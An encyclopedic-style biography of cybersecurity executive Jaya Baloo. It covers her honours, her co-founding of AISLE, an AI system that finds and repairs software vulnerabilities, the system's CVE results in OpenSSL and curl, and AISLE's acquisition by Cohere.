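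The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, formed a panel of cybersecurity and technology experts in August 2024. TechNode Global lists Baloo as a member and as Rapid7's Chief Security Officer, which suggests that she was still at Rapid7 that summer or had only just left. The regulator's statement on Mondo Visione describes a two-day event at which members also met senior technology staff from the financial industry. Fintech News Singapore reported that the panel told financial institutions to catalogue their cryptography and identify what they may need to replace. Baloo recommends the same first step, but the advice did not necessarily come from her, since the panel has thirteen members and many experts say the same.

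ISC2 and ETSI also list her as a board member of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers look for vulnerable systems on the internet and warn their owners. Neither gives the date she joined. Both also place her on the audit committee of TIIN Capital (which they misspell as "TIN"), a Dutch investor in cybersecurity companies. The NOS register confirms the committee seat for 2022 and lists her on TIIN's supervisory board in 2023.

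She also teaches at Singularity University, a company that runs courses and conferences. She said in Bizcommunity's *Q&A* (2019) that the company asked her to join its Dutch faculty in 2017 and that she trained at a NASA campus in the United States. The NOS register lists the work as paid, and the 2026 biographies still include it.

### Honours

Of Baloo's honours, the University of Twente's honorary doctorate has the clearest grounds. The university announced it in September 2021 for a ceremony that November, then postponed the ceremony because of Covid. Baloo received the degree on 20 May 2022 for her work on "the visibility and resilience to cyber-attacks", according to the University of Twente's *TUCCR Minisymposium 20-05-2022* (2022). Three professors sponsored her, including Aiko Pras, who works on internet security, and Willem Jonker, who works on databases. Her sponsors therefore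 included people who know the field, though the published reasons are short and mostly retell her career. ISC2 calls her "Dr. Jaya Baloo", but the doctorate is honorary and the university writes the title as "Dr.h.c."

The announcement also names the subject she studied at Tufts, which was international relations.

Inspiring Fifty, which picks women as role models in technology, chose Baloo for its Dutch list in 2019. That stated criterion has more to do with her example to others than with network security.

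Her other honours are industry awards and media lists. Her biographies mention a security executive award in 2015, and Bizcommunity says she was "CISO of the Year" without saying who gave the award or when. These may be the same award. The World Economic Forum's profile says she was named one of the top 100 CISOs in 2017 for her work at KPN, but not who drew up the list or how they compared the CISOs. According to the Modern CTO Podcast, Forbes put her on a 2018 list of 100 women founders in Europe to follow, which is odd because she was then an employee of KPN and AISLE did not yet exist.

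## AISLE and the move to Cohere, 2024 to 2026

The "Stealth Startup" in Baloo's later profiles was almost certainly AISLE, the company she founded with Ondrej Vlcek and Stanislav Fort. Vlcek, who had been chief executive of Avast while she ran security there, took the same post at AISLE. Fort, an AI researcher, had worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The founders set up offices in San Francisco and Prague and launched the company publicly in October 2025.

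Sources disagree about when AISLE was founded. McIntyre (2026), in *Cohere plans to acquire cyber startup Aisle*, gives 2025, but Cohere gave 2024 when it announced that it wanted to buy the company. Cohere had more reason to check, so 2024 is the better guess. Baloo may still have been at Rapid7 for part of that year.

Baloo became AISLE's chief operating officer, and by July 2026 AISLE was also calling her its CISO in announcements. Her public work in both posts was mostly interviews and press statements. Fort and the research team were responsible for the technical findings.

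### A backlog and another scanner

In a podcast interview, Bressers (2026), *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*, Baloo explained why she helped start the company. As a CISO she kept running into the same delays. After a vulnerability is published, a company's scanning tools take a while to recognise it. Then people from several departments discuss whether the flaw is real, how to fix it and whether the fix will break something else. New vulnerabilities keep arriving, so the company never clears its backlog. The flaw behind the KPN break-in had also gone unrepaired for months.

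The founders' first idea was to speed up this process with AI. Fort then decided to build a new scanner, and Baloo objected, saying "dude, we don't need another scanner". She thought security chiefs already had enough lists of problems they couldn't fix. Fort built it anyway. By her account, it raised fewer false alarms than other scanners and found flaws they had all missed, which she said "terrified the bejesus out of me".

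Her objection was a good one, and it still stands despite Fort's success, because a scanner that finds more flaws makes the backlog longer unless repairs speed up too.

### From flaw to repair

In *Accelerating to Zero*, AISLE calls its product a cyber reasoning system, meaning software that finds vulnerabilities, assesses them and proposes tested repairs with little human help.

The system first analyses the customer's source code for possible flaws. It then assesses whether each one is worth fixing, because some may be false alarms and others may be in features the customer never uses. When a flaw seems worth fixing, AI agents write a repair, using what they have learned about the code to make it resemble the work of the customer's own engineers.

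According to Daily Security Review, a security podcast, the system then tests the repair in a "stack twin", a temporary copy of the customer's software. The tests check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works. Engineers tend to put off patches they fear will break something, so a quick and convincing test could save a lot of time.

Finally, the customer's staff review and approve each repair in "copilot mode", though the customer can switch to full automation once it trusts the system. Customers can install these repairs without waiting for a patch from the software's maker, but they then run a version that differs from the maker's, and someone has to reconcile the two at the next official update.

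A stack twin catches only the problems that its tests look for. AISLE's sales page, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, says that 91% of the company's reports are correct and that reviewers accept 85% of its fixes. Even if these figures are accurate, about one report in eleven is wrong, and engineers reject about one fix in seven after the system has tested it, which is a good argument for staying in copilot mode.

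### OpenSSL and curl

AISLE mostly measures its public results in CVEs, which are numbered entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, authorised organisations assign the numbers, which let people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE can be trivial or disastrous, so a total is not very informative without the severity ratings.

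OpenSSL is a free library that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. Its January 2026 security release fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found. OpenSSL directly adopted AISLE's proposed fixes for five of them, according to the summary *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities*. AISLE also found six flaws that never got CVEs because OpenSSL fixed them before releasing the affected code.

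Twelve out of twelve is an extraordinary result for such a heavily examined library. It is a share of the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in one release, though, and nobody knows how many remain. In June the headline of The Next Web's *Avast’s former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* extended the claim to the whole year, while the article's own summary limits it to January. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker did not know about.)

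AISLE's longest series of results comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, maintains it with volunteers. In a customer story, AISLE says it reported 29 real problems in curl in late 2025, five of which received CVE identifiers, and that the project began using AISLE's system in February 2026.

| curl release | CVEs in the release | Found by AISLE |
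|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 18 | 6 |
| September 2026 | 10 pending five days before release | 6 |
| October 2026 | 24 | 18 |

The 18 CVEs in June were a record for curl at the time. AISLE found six of them, including a flaw that had been in curl since March 2001. The next most successful AI security company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each, according to AISLE (2026). AISLE's system also wrote the fixes for three of the June CVEs, and these fixes are better evidence for Baloo's original idea than the discoveries are.

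Before the October release, Stenberg asked AISLE to audit the whole program. Cohere and AISLE both say that 18 of the 24 CVEs in that release came from AISLE. But according to the title of the AISLE post that Cohere links to for this figure, the audit produced 24 CVEs, 18 of which shipped that day. Both may be true if six more AISLE findings were waiting for a later release, or somebody may have mixed up the two totals. Both versions credit AISLE with 18 CVEs in the release, which, with the five from 2025, bring its count for twelve months to 35. The company says this is far more than any other organisation has found in curl.

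### Twenty-nine reports and six CVEs

In the September round, only some of AISLE's reports became CVEs. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. He had tried Anthropic's security model, Mythos, and OpenAI's Codex Security. Mythos could find nothing more, and Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29" the next day.

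The curl security team checked the 29 reports. It gave six of them CVE numbers, rated all six as low severity and fixed them in the 2 September release. It rejected one report as a false alarm. AISLE says the remaining 22 were real but minor bugs.

About a fifth of the reports became CVEs, but the rest were still useful. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could gain something from it, such as reading someone else's data. If a program crashes because its user chose an odd combination of settings, somebody should fix the bug, but it doesn't need an entry in a catalogue of security flaws. The maintainers decide whether a bug counts as a vulnerability, and another project might decide differently. In June, AISLE reported three errors in the way curl handles memory, a common source of security flaws, and none of them became a CVE.

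The six CVEs are real, but "six out of 29" may not be an exact fraction, because the dates in Fort's account don't quite match. Fort writes that AISLE reported three of the six on 24 August, two on 26 August and one on 27 August, yet Stenberg had already counted 29 reports by 25 August. AISLE may have sent a batch first and filed some of the formal reports later, or three of the six may never have been among the 29.

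In her September interview, Baloo said she thought AISLE had eight CVEs from this round, with more reports still to analyse, but that she didn't know the current figure. Six is the better number because AISLE's total of 35 adds up only with six.

### Comparing AISLE with Mythos and Codex Security

Fort's post ends by calling the result "six to zero". The comparison is unusually good in two ways. Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE started, so AISLE could not choose weak tools to compare itself with afterwards. The curl team, which had no product to sell, decided which findings were real. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern there: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow".

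The zero is less impressive given that Mythos had already searched curl. Stenberg wrote that it couldn't find "any more", and in May he had reported that it scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and found one issue that he accepted, according to an earlier AISLE post. Fort says the rest of its output was four false alarms. AISLE had been searching curl since autumn 2025, so it had missed the flaw that Mythos found in May. Each tool has found something after the other had searched, although AISLE has found far more.

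The effort also differed. Stenberg used the other two tools, while AISLE's own experts ran theirs, after a public post that practically invited them to try. Fort gives no running time or cost for any of the three. Stenberg praises AISLE's findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans", so the people who checked the output before it reached curl probably deserve some of the credit. In a fair test, the same outsiders would run every tool on the same version of the code with the same budget.

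AISLE says it finds vulnerabilities ten times more cheaply than Mythos. To check this, an outsider would need the cost per confirmed flaw for both tools on the same code. AISLE also chooses which contests to write about. In June Mythos found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed since the 1990s, according to a headline from The Register in AISLE's *Newsroom*.

These comparisons support AISLE's larger argument that the system around an AI model matters more than the model. The company has built a scanner called Open Analyzer that runs small, free models in parallel, according to daily.dev. The curl results are strong evidence that laboratories other than the largest can do this work. But nobody has published curl results from the same system with both a weak model and a strong one, so the choice of model may still matter. Cohere takes the more cautious view that the model and the system can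 strengthen each other.

Stenberg's opinion is probably worth more than the score. He had been sceptical of using AI to find security flaws, and his project, curl, closed its bug bounty, which paid people to report flaws, because poor AI-generated reports had overwhelmed it. He now says that "AISLE is awesome" and that it has helped curl fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. AISLE chose those quotations for a page advertising its product, but he also let the company audit his code and accepted 18 CVEs from it in a single release.

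### Baloo on AI and on CVE numbers

Vlcek argues that AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders, and that automatic repair can reverse this. In a 2026 SD Times podcast about Mythos, *Anthropic's Mythos Project and AI Vulnerabilities (With Jaya Baloo of AISLE)*, Baloo instead emphasised that defenders were already failing to keep up with the number of vulnerabilities. According to the episode notes, the argument is that AI has highlighted this problem without making it worse.

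Baloo is right that the backlog is older than the current AI tools, as her own career shows. But AI seems to have made some things worse. Stenberg's project had to deal with a flood of bad reports and then a flood of good ones, both largely from AI. The good reports make curl safer only for users who install the new version, and many companies that use curl have the slow departments she complained about.

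In the September interview she said AISLE tries to "underpromise, overdeliver" and be a little humble. The company's headlines are less modest.

In July 2026 AISLE became a CVE Numbering Authority, which allows it to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. CyberScoop pointed out that this permission is narrow. In AISLE's announcement, Baloo said that coordinated disclosure "starts with holding your own products to the same standard" that a company expects of others. Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

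On 26 August AISLE announced that it had wider authority to assign CVE numbers to software flaws under ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It can now number flaws it discovers in other people's software if no other authority covers that software, according to ThreatCluster's *AISLE Expands CVE Numbering Authority Scope Under ENISA*. Baloo said in AISLE's statement that this would make disclosure faster, more accurate and better coordinated.

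AISLE's right to assign CVE numbers will probably make disclosure faster, especially for small projects that have nobody to ask for one. But AISLE promotes itself with its CVE total, which grew from more than 225 in June to more than 500 in October, and it can now add to that total itself. This concern doesn't apply to AISLE's best-known results, because the January OpenSSL results predate the right and curl's maintainers make their own decisions. For later totals, it would help to know how many of the numbers AISLE assigned.

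### The sale to Cohere

Cohere announced on 15 October 2026 that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a step that comes before a final contract. The company did not immediately disclose the deal's price, structure or expected closing date (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*).

Cohere sells what it calls "sovereign AI" to governments and businesses that want to keep control of their data. Some of these customers run it on computers with no internet connection. AISLE was a natural purchase because its system can work with smaller models on a customer's own machines.

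AISLE told its customers on 10 November that the sale was complete and that it would now serve them as Cohere Cyber. Cohere introduced Baloo as its first CISO on 12 November and announced the completion of the sale on 13 November. Nichols (2026) reported the completion the same day in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*.

After the sale, the founders took separate roles at Cohere. Vlcek leads Cohere Cyber, which sells security products, and Fort leads research on AI security and works on Cohere's models. Baloo is responsible for security across the whole company, according to Cohere's announcement of the completed sale. She therefore no longer has an operating role in the business she co-founded, and has returned to the kind of work she did at KPN, Avast and Rapid7.

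In *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*, published on the Czech site Lupa.cz, Brejlová calls Baloo both CISO and "technologickou ředitelkou (CIO)". The second title seems to confuse two jobs, since the Czech words mean technology director and CIO normally stands for chief information officer. Cohere already has a chief technology officer, Ivan Zhang, and it names Baloo only as CISO in its October and November announcements. CISO is therefore the title to use unless Cohere confirms another.

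Cohere had advertised for a CISO in May 2026, five months before the letter of intent, so it did not create the post for Baloo. The advertisement, *Chief Information Security Officer (CISO)*, covers office systems, cloud infrastructure, AI development and business operations. The person hired would "build the playbook" for the company's security programme, which evidently already existed.
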